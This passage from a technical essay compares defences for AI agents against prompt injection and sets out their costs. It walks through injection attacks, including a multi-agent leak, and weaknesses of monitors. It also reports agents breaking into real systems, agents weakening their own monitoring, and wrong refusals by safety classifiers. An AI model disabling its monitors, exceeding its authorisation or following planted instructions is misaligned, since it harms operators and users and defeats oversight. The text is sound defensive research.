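A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old policy did not. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold together, makes this comparison without a language model. Suppose the current policy lets the agent pay only the printing firm, and a planted instruction leads the model to propose the attacker's account in its place. The new policy still allows only one payee, but it permits a payment that the old one did not, so Progent asks for approval.

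On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. In this test, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The rate was 2.5% when they kept the first draft throughout, and zero when a person reviewed the first draft and every expansion. They assumed that this reviewer knew enough about security to refuse malicious addresses. Only 6% of the updates needed approval. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before on both benchmarks.

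Approval is therefore rare but important. The solver can determine whether a new policy allows more than the old one, but not whether the extra permission is wise. A finance manager asked to add a supplier's new bank account still has to check that the supplier really changed banks.

A company can limit the damage from a bad approval by adding fixed rules that the model cannot override. Progent applies these rules first and uses the task's own policy only for calls that the fixed rules neither allow nor forbid. In the invoice example, the finance department would make its ban on unlisted accounts a fixed rule and let the model draft the rest of the policy. If a company, a developer and a user all have fixed rules, Progent applies them in order of priority, so no one can loosen rules set by someone with higher priority.

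### A plan that the invoices cannot change

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. A planning model sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and from these it writes a complete program. For the invoices, the program might do the following:

1. Fetch the new invoices.
2. Have a second model extract the supplier's name and the amount from each.
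3. Look up the supplier's account in the approved list.
4. Pay the amount to that account.

The second model reads the invoices but has no tools. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can check the call against a policy chosen by whoever set up the agent, such as a rule that private data may go only to people allowed to read it.

A planted instruction cannot add a step to this program, such as emailing the supplier list to a competitor. But it can affect the values the program uses. If it makes the second model read $190 as $1,900, the program will pay $1,900. An agent that pays invoices therefore needs limits on payments even if nobody can change its plan.

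*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao et al., 2026) reprints CaMeL's original AgentDojo results for two models. With o4-mini, one of 963 attacks succeeded, and the agent's task completion rate ranged from 62.5% in banking to 81.4% in office work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only about half the tasks in three areas and 1.4% in travel. A planner has to write code for data it has not seen, and some models are much better at this than others.

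Peters-Gill and colleagues then found that the protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In their example, one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent notifications. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, but a database entry contained an instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents correctly handled the entry as untrusted data. However, the coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole message as a request from its user. The model wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the outside address.

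Each agent had followed its own rules correctly but, as with SwitchWare's "node safe" programs, that did not make the whole system safe.

The remedy was to give agents two channels to one another, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. On average across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the two channels. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off all data policies for these tests, so the figures reflect only the effect of separating the plan from the data.

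Agents complete fewer tasks with the separation. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for several agents, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the two channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. These two models also gained the least security against the AgentDojo attacks.

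### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result keeps the restrictions of both. A summary of a trusted and an untrusted document is therefore untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document and Bob, Carla and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both.

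The layer then applies general rules to these labels. The agent may take an action with serious consequences only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision, and it may send data only to people whom that data's label permits. The organisation that runs the agent writes these rules, and someone also has to decide how to label each source.

Once an ordinary agent had read an invoice, these rules would treat its whole conversation as untrusted, and the layer would refuse every payment, even legitimate ones. FIDES reduces this problem by storing untrusted text in a variable. The planning model receives only the variable's name, which it can pass to a tool. It can also have an isolated model answer a question about the text. If the answer can only be yes or no, an attacker has very little influence over it, and the policy may let the agent act on it. The invoice agent could take the account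 and the amount from the company's own purchase order, and use the isolated model only to check whether the invoice matches.

With GPT-4o and no checks, 152 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. With the checks, none did, whether the agent was FIDES or an ordinary one. The advantage of FIDES is that it completes more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks, except in travel:

| Share of tasks completed, without attacks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
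|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four areas fell from 84% to 50%. Many of the banking tasks failed by design, because they require the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and do what it says, which the policy forbids. Costa and colleagues left the yes-or-no answers out of this test. Results were better with OpenAI's o1 model, which handled the variables more capably. It completed 68% of the travel tasks, for example.

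The perfect security score also depended on how the paper labeled the data. It marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. A company doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face, so it must either distrust nearly everything or risk trusting the wrong source.

Later work confirms that these defenses improve security but reduce the number of tasks agents complete. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied the FIDES policy to AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent. The agent completed only 33.2% of its tasks under that policy, compared with 62.5% under a different policy based on where the data had come from. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that, like CaMeL, plans before it reads. Without label checks, only four of 949 attacks succeeded against it, all in banking. Adding the checks stopped those four but reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%.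 About half of all runs ended because the agent tried to use untrusted output in a call that required trusted values.

A layer can ask a person about such calls instead of refusing them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, a successor to FIDES built on its code. Prudentia's model can see the labels and rules and take them into account when planning. With one model, Prudentia needed up to 2.9 times less human approval than a basic agent held to the same level of security.

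### Gateways and policy engines

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to build the agent in a particular way. A gateway can work with an existing agent, because many agents now reach their tools through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Progent can run as a gateway. Without changing the agent's code, the user changes the addresses in its settings so that its traffic to the language model and the tools passes through Progent.

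Shi and colleagues moved AgentDojo's tools to MCP and tested this with OpenHands, a software development agent, and with a team of agents built on Microsoft's AutoGen. Around 1% of attacks on OpenHands succeeded, and for the AutoGen team, Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. However, a gateway cannot check tools built into the agent, because calls to them never leave the program. Progent can check those calls too if the developer adds a few lines to the agent's code.

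*APPA* (2026) describes a system that adds label checks to ordinary agents and to protocol gateways, without permanently separating a planning model from a reading model. When the system refuses a call, it works out which permitted steps would make the call acceptable, such as getting approval from someone with the right authority.

Companies already have software that can make a gateway's decisions. A policy engine takes a description of a request, compares it with written rules and returns an answer. Open Policy Agent is an open-source engine of this kind, and Cedar is a language for writing precise rules about who may do what. Cedar's designers include Michael Hicks, who worked on PLAN in the 1990s. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have long offered policy languages for controlling access to their cloud services. The finance department's limits on payments would be easy to write in such a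 language, because they depend only on the account, the amount and an existing list.

Shi and colleagues argue that these languages do not suit agents, whose needs change while they work. That is a good objection to relying on these languages for everything, but it applies less to an agent with one narrow job, such as paying invoices, because its rules can stay the same from week to week.

### When the rules or the code come from outside

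In most of these designs, the organisation that runs the agent supplies the checking program, as the operator did in the programmable switch model. Other parties can still add code or influence the rules, and those cases resemble capsules.

The closest is TACIT, by Odersky and colleagues. The agent writes a short Scala program and submits it through MCP, instead of calling tools one by one. A compiler checks the program before it runs. Each file or network connection the program may use appears in it as an object called a capability, and the compiler works out which capabilities each piece of code can reach. Confidential data comes in a sealed container that accepts only code without capabilities. The agent's program can therefore have an isolated model summarise a secret contract, but the compiler rejects a program that would send the contract's text over the network.

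Like a capsule router, TACIT runs code written by whoever wants the task done, and Odersky and colleagues assume that this party may be hostile. As in PLAN, the language provides the protection. PLAN's programs always finish, but TACIT lets agents write recursive code, which may run forever. An endless program would be a smaller problem here than on a shared router, because it would tie up the company's own machine rather than a stranger's. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of the 963 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against TACIT, and the agent completed from 40% of tasks (messaging) to 64% (travel).

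CaMeL's planning model also writes a program, in a version of Python without user-defined functions. This program is less like a capsule, because the model writes it before reading anything an outsider could have planted.

A supplier that writes its own tool's description can influence the rules by making the tool sound necessary for a task that does not need it. Progent's model drafts its policy partly from tool descriptions, CaMeL's planner also relies on them, and Costa and colleagues state that FIDES treats them as trustworthy. Most of the attacks that got past Progent on ASB similarly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues thought that even a person would struggle to tell them apart without knowing beforehand which to trust. Rules that people had written with that knowledge stopped all of these attacks.

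Labels raise the same difficulty. FIDES gets them from small programs that Costa and colleagues wrote themselves and wrapped around each tool. If a company let the tools' suppliers write these programs, a dishonest supplier could label its own output as trusted, and the layer would then let that output influence payments.

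## Whether to check actions inside the agent, at the tools or in between

The finance department's ban on unlisted accounts could take effect at three points. The agent could read the rule and refuse to make a forbidden payment, the bank could refuse to carry it out, or a gateway between them could stop the request. Different information about the payment is available at each point, and a different party controls each one.

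### Inside the agent

The agent has the most context for judging an action. Suppose a supplier asks for copies of last year's orders. A gateway sees an email with an attachment going to an approved address. The agent has also read the earlier correspondence and the manager's instructions, so it can better judge whether the supplier has any reason to want the orders. An outside layer acts only after the agent has finished reasoning, and has to infer the agent's reasons from the request.

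*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent to an employee. No company can write a rule for every situation, so it relies on staff who understand why a rule exists and can apply it to cases its author did not foresee. In the paper's design, the agent receives the company's rules, with the reason for each, and consults them before every important action. It writes down which rules apply and then proceeds, revises the action or passes the decision to a person.

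They tested this on an agent that orders stock for supermarkets, running four situations ten times each with different wording. The agent decided correctly in 38 of the 40 runs, and all 19 decisions it passed to a person needed one. The extra reasoning took 0.65 seconds on average. One of the two errors involved a $45,000 order, which required human approval because it was above $10,000. The agent had retrieved the right rules and recognised the conflict, but still decided wrongly. A program that compared the order's value with the $10,000 limit would not have made this mistake.

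Bandara and colleagues conclude that rules inside the agent's reasoning work better than rules enforced from outside, but they did not test an outside layer on the same tasks. Their main example of an agent going beyond the letter of its rules is also weak. When an attacker's message pointed the agent to an unregistered supplier, it chose a registered one instead. But one of its rules already said to contact only registered suppliers, so a fixed check against the register would have worked too. They acknowledge that the same question can produce different answers and that a prompt injection can make a forbidden action seem acceptable. They recommend adding a deterministic layer where a company needs certainty.

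A stronger argument for this position is that better training can improve the model's behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A better-behaved model makes fewer bad requests of every kind, including kinds that no rule covers.

If the only checks are inside the agent, nothing else can stop a harmful action when the agent's reasoning goes wrong. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had broken into real systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet, and that their reasoning was biased towards treating those systems as simulated. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. It also argues that a model should behave well even when other layers fail,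 as the isolation did here.

### At the tools

A bank can block a payment completely because the money cannot move without the bank, no matter how an attacker misled the agent or which route the request took. The bank also has current information, such as the account's balance and the payments other people have already made from it.

The bank does not know what its customer wanted. Many web services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without learning the password. An OAuth permission usually covers a type of action, such as making transfers, so a customer who wants an agent to send Bob $100 has to let it make transfers in general. A spending limit helps only a little. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a $500 limit does not mean that an agent told to pay $100 may pay $499.

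The PAuth system gives each service the user's request and lets the service work out which calls to expect. For example, a customer might write, "If the balance of my Citi credit card is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account."

1. The customer signs the request, so the agent cannot alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. A language model at Chase translates the request into a short program. This model sees no outside data in which an attacker could hide instructions. Chase never runs the program. Ordinary software extracts from it the one call that Chase should expect, a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the balance, provided the balance is over $1,000.
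3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi answers $1,200 and signs the answer.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches Citi's signed answer. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000 and that a quarter of it is 300, and makes the payment.

If a prompt injection changes the amount to $301 or the recipient to someone called John, Chase asks the customer before paying. Neither bank has to trust the agent or the software that carries messages between them.

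Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 ordinary tasks and 634 calls in which they had changed a value, substituted another tool or skipped a condition. PAuth let every ordinary task through, and it stopped every altered call and asked the user. Once a service has worked out the right call, an altered one will not match it, so the test mainly shows that the language models translated clear requests correctly.

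Many real requests are less clear. For example, "Pay this week's invoices" contains no amounts. PAuth treats any value that a model has to read from a document as unverifiable, so the bank would ask the customer about each payment. The agent can avoid this by copying the amounts and accounts into the request and having the customer sign the new version, but then the customer has to notice if one of the invoices is forged.

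Checking at the tools also depends on the tools' owners, because only services that adopt PAuth apply its checks. Each of those services sees the user's whole request, including parts that concern other companies. Sharma and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since a service cannot verify that an agent is carrying out a task faithfully without knowing the task.

Requests that pass through a chain of agents are also harder to check. If one agent passes work to a second, which passes it to a third, the service at the end needs to check whether a person authorised the request. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every service along such a chain trace the authority back to that person. Services also have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, so they cannot automatically detect when an agent passes on more authority than it received.

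### In between

An agent's requests to every service pass through a gateway. If the agent reads a confidential customer list and then emails an outsider, the database and the email provider each receive an ordinary request, and only the gateway can connect the two. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a check of this kind. The agent receives a labelled reference to the confidential data it reads, and the system treats a later message to an outside recipient as a disclosure. A monitor that covers the whole job can also catch a problem that builds up gradually. OpenAI describes a monitor that reviews the full sequence of a model's actions and can pause the session.

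The gateway can also be protected from the agent. In *aiAuthZ*, the policy, keys and passwords are all on the gateway's side, and the agent has no credentials to read or change them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that a model cannot get past such a gateway by persuasion, because an action the gateway refuses never reaches the service.

That is true only if the agent has no other way to reach the service. Withholding passwords makes other routes less useful. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026), the agent receives a reference that works only through the gateway, so it has nothing to log in with if it finds another route. Still, a company cannot easily confirm that it has closed every route. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* acknowledges that its evidence covers only the routes its users have declared, and that nobody can inspect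 a machine's software and list every effect the machine might have.

The gateway must also hold each request until it has decided whether to allow it. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the company's monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent does not undo the action. Such a monitor may flag a first payment too late to stop it, though it can still prevent later ones.

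### Agent security as a networking problem

In August 2026, Tran and colleagues made a general case for checking actions between the agent and its tools. They argue that networks have long protected machines that do not trust one another by placing controls at the boundaries between them. They treat an agent as a new kind of machine on the network and borrow three principles.

The first is central control, as in SANE and Ethane. One policy applies throughout a company's network, but it works only if all traffic passes through a checkpoint.

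Capabilities, the second principle, are permissions that a sender must obtain before it can send. The idea comes from two proposals for stopping floods of unwanted traffic, SIFF (2004) and TVA (2005). In TVA, which Wetherall co-designed, the receiver grants the permission, and devices in the network discard traffic that lacks it. For an agent, a capability would specify a destination, a type of data and a purpose. It might let the invoice agent send order numbers to the printing firm to query a bill. A trusted authority would issue the capability, the agent could not forge it, and the company could revoke it.

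The third principle is denial by default, from "Off by default!", a 2005 proposal by Timothy Roscoe, Scott Shenker and others. An agent starts with no permission to contact anyone or send anything.

Tran and colleagues say that these ideas have a "long and well-tested history". That description fits central control better than capabilities. TVA needed devices across the Internet to check permissions, so, like active networking, it depended on many operators installing something new. A company that uses capabilities only for its own agents avoids this problem.

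Their design has a control plane, which holds the policy, and a sidecar beside each agent. Unlike Ethane's controller, this control plane takes no part in individual decisions. It sends the sidecars the rules, labels for sensitive data, risk thresholds and a list of AI models approved for judging requests. A request then passes through the sidecar as follows:

1. A gateway intercepts it. This applies to tool calls, file access, use of the agent's memory and messages to other agents.
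2. A classifier looks at the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and the risk, and sends the request to one of two engines.
3. The deterministic engine handles clear cases, such as a tool that the agent may not use or a limit on the number of requests. The context-aware engine handles the rest. It considers the user's intention, the current task, the agent's role and its recent actions.
4. The gateway carries out the engine's decision and records it.

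The second engine is for disclosures that fixed rules handle badly. Tran and colleagues give the example of medical details that belong in a health application but reach a restaurant's booking service. Even this case requires some judgment, since the restaurant should know about a nut allergy but not a diagnosis of depression.

For a way to describe such cases, they turn to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes between them. Tran and colleagues would turn these norms into a function that runs on every transfer:

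`check_flow(sender, recipient, task, labels)`

They criticise earlier systems for letting a model apply the norms, because the outcome then varies. With sufficiently detailed labels, `check_flow` could give fixed answers. But their design also uses models to judge requests, so the hard cases would apparently still depend on a model. That model is harder to attack outside the agent, but its judgments can still vary.

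Another detail conflicts with their principle that a trusted authority should issue capabilities so that agents cannot simply claim them. When an agent starts up, it declares its own role and trust level, and the control plane derives its capabilities from that declaration. A company would need to set the role and trust level itself.

The paper presents a reference design without a prototype, tests against attacks or measurements of delay. Tests of other systems, such as Progent, support the deterministic half of the design, but the paper's main proposal, combining the two halves, remains untested.

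### Whether the sidecar passes the end-to-end test

Tran and colleagues also argue that their design satisfies the end-to-end argument, which leaves a function to the endpoints when only they can perform it completely. The endpoint here, they say, is the agent, and an agent that an attacker can manipulate cannot reliably stop its own leaks. The sidecar sees every outgoing request, so it "leaves no part of the job to be completed elsewhere".

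The point about the agent is convincing. Reed and colleagues allowed an exception for endpoints that cannot cooperate, and a manipulated agent fits that description well. They also cared more about who supplies the code than about which machine runs it, and here the company responsible for the agent supplies the policy.

But even if the agent cannot do the job, the sidecar may not be able to either. The strict form of the argument also requires the network's version to be complete, and Tran and colleagues admit three limits that count against its being complete.

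Their context-aware engine can be misled by what the agent tells it. The sidecar can check a payment against a list of accounts using only the request and the list, but to judge whether an email suits its purpose, the engine needs information about that purpose. If the agent supplies that information, a forged invoice that misled the agent can mislead the engine too. Anthropic found a similar weakness in one of its monitors, which read a model's reasoning, accepted its claim that the surroundings were simulated, and would have missed the most serious incident. Reasoning may also become less useful as evidence, since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down.

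A partial remedy is to get the user's request without going through the agent. In *aiAuthZ*, users sign their messages and send them to the gateway, which verifies them. For the same reason, PAuth gives services a signed request. The gateway then has a reliable record of what the user asked for, but it still has to determine what the agent has read since then and whether any of it was true.

The sidecar also cannot track data after it leaves the company. It can control whether a delivery firm receives a customer's address, but not whether the firm sells it. Tran and colleagues recommend using trusted outside services or adding further safeguards, so part of the job must still be done outside the sidecar. They could reply that the job is only to control what leaves the company. That narrower claim is easier to defend, but it covers less than protecting privacy.

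Finally, the sidecar checks only what agents send, so it can limit the damage from a prompt injection but does not stop it from reaching the agent. Checking incoming messages too would require information from the sender, and a hostile sender can lie or use a channel the sidecar cannot read. Tran and colleagues suggest that senders could attach verifiable labels agreed in advance. An attacker would not ask for a label, but the company could treat everything unlabelled as untrusted. FIDES can already do this without help from senders, but only in agents built for it, and Tran and colleagues want a layer that works with any agent.

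Even for outgoing requests, the claim assumes that the sidecar sees everything and that the agent cannot interfere with it. Anthropic's misconfigured tests show that a barrier can be missing when everyone believes it is there. In October, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that agents at OpenAI had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. Tran and colleagues put the control plane out of the agent's reach, but the sidecars run alongside the agents. An agent that maintains a company's software may have good reason to change settings on the machine where its sidecar runs, so the company would have to run the sidecar on a different machine.

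The bank is also an endpoint of a payment, and an attacker who has misled the agent has not also misled the bank. For payments, the end-to-end argument therefore favours a final check at the bank, with the gateway as a useful earlier one. *Bounded Agents* takes this view of its own gateway, which adds to the service's checks rather than replacing them. Disclosures are different. If an agent is about to email a customer list to a competitor, the competitor has no reason to refuse it, so the gateway is the last place where anyone can stop the message.

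Some mistakes break no rule. An agent might pay an approved supplier the correct amount for goods that never arrived. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that authorisation limits what an agent can do but does not make its behaviour competent or benign. If no rule requires proof of delivery, the payment passes every check outside the agent, and only the agent's own judgment can prevent it.

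## What checking costs, and how the layer itself can fail

Active networking was too slow for the core of the Internet because a fast router had only a few hundred processor cycles for each packet. An enforcement layer for AI agents has far more time for each check. Suppose a task needs 50 tool calls that take 3 seconds each, including the model's time to decide on each one, for a total of 150 seconds. If checking each call against fixed rules takes 5 milliseconds, the checks add a quarter of a second, or about 0.2%. If a model checks each call instead and takes 1 second, the checks add 50 seconds, or 33%.

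### How long the checks take

Measured rule checks are about as fast as the example assumes. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a layer for agents on a user's own computer, whose rules took 0.2 milliseconds on average in a test of nine requests. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports that a working product took about 1 millisecond to check permissions and 4 to scan the content for confidential data, but 6 to write a record to the database.

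Model-based checks can take longer than a second. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, in which a model reviews each shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) that a coding agent wants to run. The median review took 3.2 seconds. *SARC* (2026) calls any check that needs another model call "structurally suspect", partly because it doubles the delay at each step. This criticism is about right for a layer that sends every call to a model, but most calls don't need a model to check them.

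If f is the share of calls that go to a model, c the length of the model's check and t the normal length of a call, the task takes longer by the fraction

f × c / t

The layer in *Agent-Sentry* (2026) first looks at where the values in a call came from, and asks a model only if the answer is unclear. The model took 1.2 seconds per check. It had to judge 3.1% of actions when a trained classifier did the first sorting, and 31% when simple rules did. Applied to the 150-second task, these measurements give:

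| Kind of check | Time per check | Added to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules alone | 0.2 milliseconds | Under 0.01% |
| Permissions, content scan and record | About 11 milliseconds | 0.4% |
| Model judges 3.1% of calls | 1.2 seconds | 1.2% |
| Model judges 31% of calls | 1.2 seconds | 12% |
| Model judges every call | 3.2 seconds | 107% |

Another way to save time is to use the model once, in advance. In *VIGIL* (2026), a model translates an agent's written instructions into formal rules, and a solver then applies them. The delay averaged 4.38 seconds for a whole run, and 92.5% of that was the translation, which a company could store and reuse.

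Many real agents are slower than the one in the example, so checks add a smaller share to their running time. *ActPlane* (2026) reports that one turn of an agent's model takes 2 to 10 seconds, and at 10 seconds per call the 1-second check adds 10%. In customer-service tests of the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, enforcement changed the mean running time by less than 7%.

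The speed objection therefore hardly applies to fixed rules. It is partly valid for a layer in which a model judges every call. But a company can tolerate an invoice run that takes five minutes instead of two and a half, whereas a router that falls behind loses packets.

### Wrong refusals

A refused call can cost more than a slow one. If a layer wrongly blocks a share q of legitimate calls, each independently of the others, the chance that a task of n calls suffers at least one wrong refusal is

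1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a layer is wrong about 1% of legitimate calls (q = 1%) and its errors are independent, it would interrupt 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of tasks that make 50 such calls (n = 50).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* has some of the best measurements of this. In auto mode, a model-based classifier approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in the user's place. A quick first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. By the formula, the first stage alone would interrupt about 99% of 50-call tasks, and the two together about 18%.

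The second stage also lets more harmful actions through. On 52 real cases where Claude had exceeded what the user authorised, adding this stage raised the share that the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%.

The formula is only a rough guide, because wrong refusals are not independent. A layer that wrongly refuses a tool once will probably do so again, so wrong refusals affect fewer tasks but do more damage to each.

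Small tests can also miss a high rate of wrongly blocked calls. *Parallax* (2026) reports that a layer with its default settings blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. But a layer that wrongly blocked nearly 6% of calls would still get that result one time in twenty, and it would interrupt about 95% of 50-call tasks. At its strictest setting, the tested layer blocked 18 of the 50 actions. Most of those refusals came from a classifier trained to recognise prompt injections in text, which misclassified ordinary file and email actions as attacks.

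In tests of *StepGuard* (2026), 43.6% of the 307 false alarms were harmless uses of sensitive tools. Wu and colleagues show why the text of a request may not be enough to tell harmless uses from dangerous ones. The command `make clean` runs whatever instructions a project's files list under `clean`, so it can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command did hidden damage, and paired each with a harmless task that used the same command. An approver that read only the conversation and the command blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. Caper runs the command in an isolated environment, shows the approver what changed, and restores the earlier state if the approver objects. It blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks and stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous ones. This works well for files,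 but a company can't test a bank payment by making it and then undoing it.

The harm from a wrong refusal depends on whether the agent can find another way to do its task. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually finds an alternative, so Anthropic counts a wrong refusal as a single retry. But if the layer wrongly refuses a supplier's account, the invoice agent has no other acceptable account to pay. In tests of *AgentGuard* (2026), which gives a coding agent rules learned from earlier misbehaviour, the rules made 129 of 300 runs safer, but 55 runs lost some legitimate work.

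Refusing an action can also help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that simple fixed checks raised the task completion rate by blocking wrong database changes that would have ruined the rest of the task.

Tests of an enforcement layer need to measure missed attacks and blocked legitimate requests together. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each attack with related legitimate requests, and credits an agent for resisting the attack only in proportion to its success on those requests. The two defences tested did not consistently improve this combined score.

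### People who approve without reading

A layer can pass doubtful calls to a person, but this helps only if the person reads them. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

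Anthropic was comparing its own product with the alternative, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Engineers might be more careful with their own systems. But evidence from real use also suggests that people stop paying attention. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described clicking through repeated requests without looking closely, and another sometimes bypassed them from the start. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking.

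In 31 cases, the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

People object when a request gives them something worth reading. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. A company should therefore ask for approval rarely, and about decisions a person can judge. The invoice policy's $2,000 threshold does this if few invoices exceed it. If most do, the finance manager may soon approve them out of habit.

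### Harm that no single action reveals

Active networking raised safety objections partly because strangers supplied the code, which is mostly not a concern when a company writes its own rules. The other concern, that steps which each look ordinary can together do harm, still applies to agents. Wetherall's bouncing capsule overloaded a link this way, and under the invoice policy an agent could pay a $6,500 bill in four instalments of $1,625 without ever needing the finance manager's approval.

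Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that cover the agent's whole sequence of actions, which they call its path. They define a policy as a function

π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here A is the agent, P the steps it has taken so far, s the action it now proposes, and Σ a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. The result is the probability that the action would break the policy. Ordinary access control is a simple case that uses only the agent and the type of action.

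Their rule against leaks applies when an agent wants to send something outside the organisation. It calculates a score by dividing the highest sensitivity rating of any data the agent has read by the highest value on the scale. On a scale that goes up to 5, an email to a supplier scores 0.4 if the invoice agent has read only the supplier list, rated 2, and 1 if it has also read the salary file, rated 5. The layer can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps, and whether a person has approved, so it does not have to reread the history each time.

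The shared record is meant to help detect harm that involves several agents. For example, a bank may have to keep what its advisers know about pending deals from its traders. If an advisory agent reads about a deal and then gives a task to a trading agent, each may have stayed within its own permissions. Only a layer that follows both agents can detect that information about the deal may have passed between them.

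These rules catch more than checks on single actions do, but they can block more legitimate work. The leak rule uses what the agent has read and ignores what the email contains, so once the agent has opened the salary file, even an email asking a harmless question about an order scores 1. FIDES failed to complete many tasks for a similar reason.

Adding policies can make this worse. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of all policies into one:

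v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₙ)

If ten policies each give an action a score of 0.05, the combined score is about 0.40. A layer that blocks anything above 0.3 would block the action, even though each policy scored it low. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy without enforcing it and recording what it would have blocked. Their company, Kyvvu, is developing such a layer. Its scores currently express how serious a concern is, and nobody has checked them against actual violations, so multiplying them as if they were probabilities is hard to justify. Their paper contains no measurements.

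It also assumes that agents do not plan their way around the rules. The paper calls this assumption fragile, and the OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring give some reason to doubt it.

### Allowances for sub-agents

Agents can start other agents, much as capsules could create further capsules. PLAN limited this by making each packet share its allowance of hops with the packets it created. A company could split an agent's budget in the same way. If the invoice agent has $10,000 for the week and passes $3,000 to each of two sub-agents, it keeps $4,000, and the three together cannot spend more than the original $10,000. A shared allowance of steps or new agents could similarly stop a runaway chain of agents starting other agents.

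A limit on tool calls controls harm less well than a hop limit controls network use, because each hop uses about the same amount of the network, while one tool call can be far more harmful than another. A limit of 50 calls prevents an endless loop, but it doesn't stop an agent from giving away the whole customer list in a single email.

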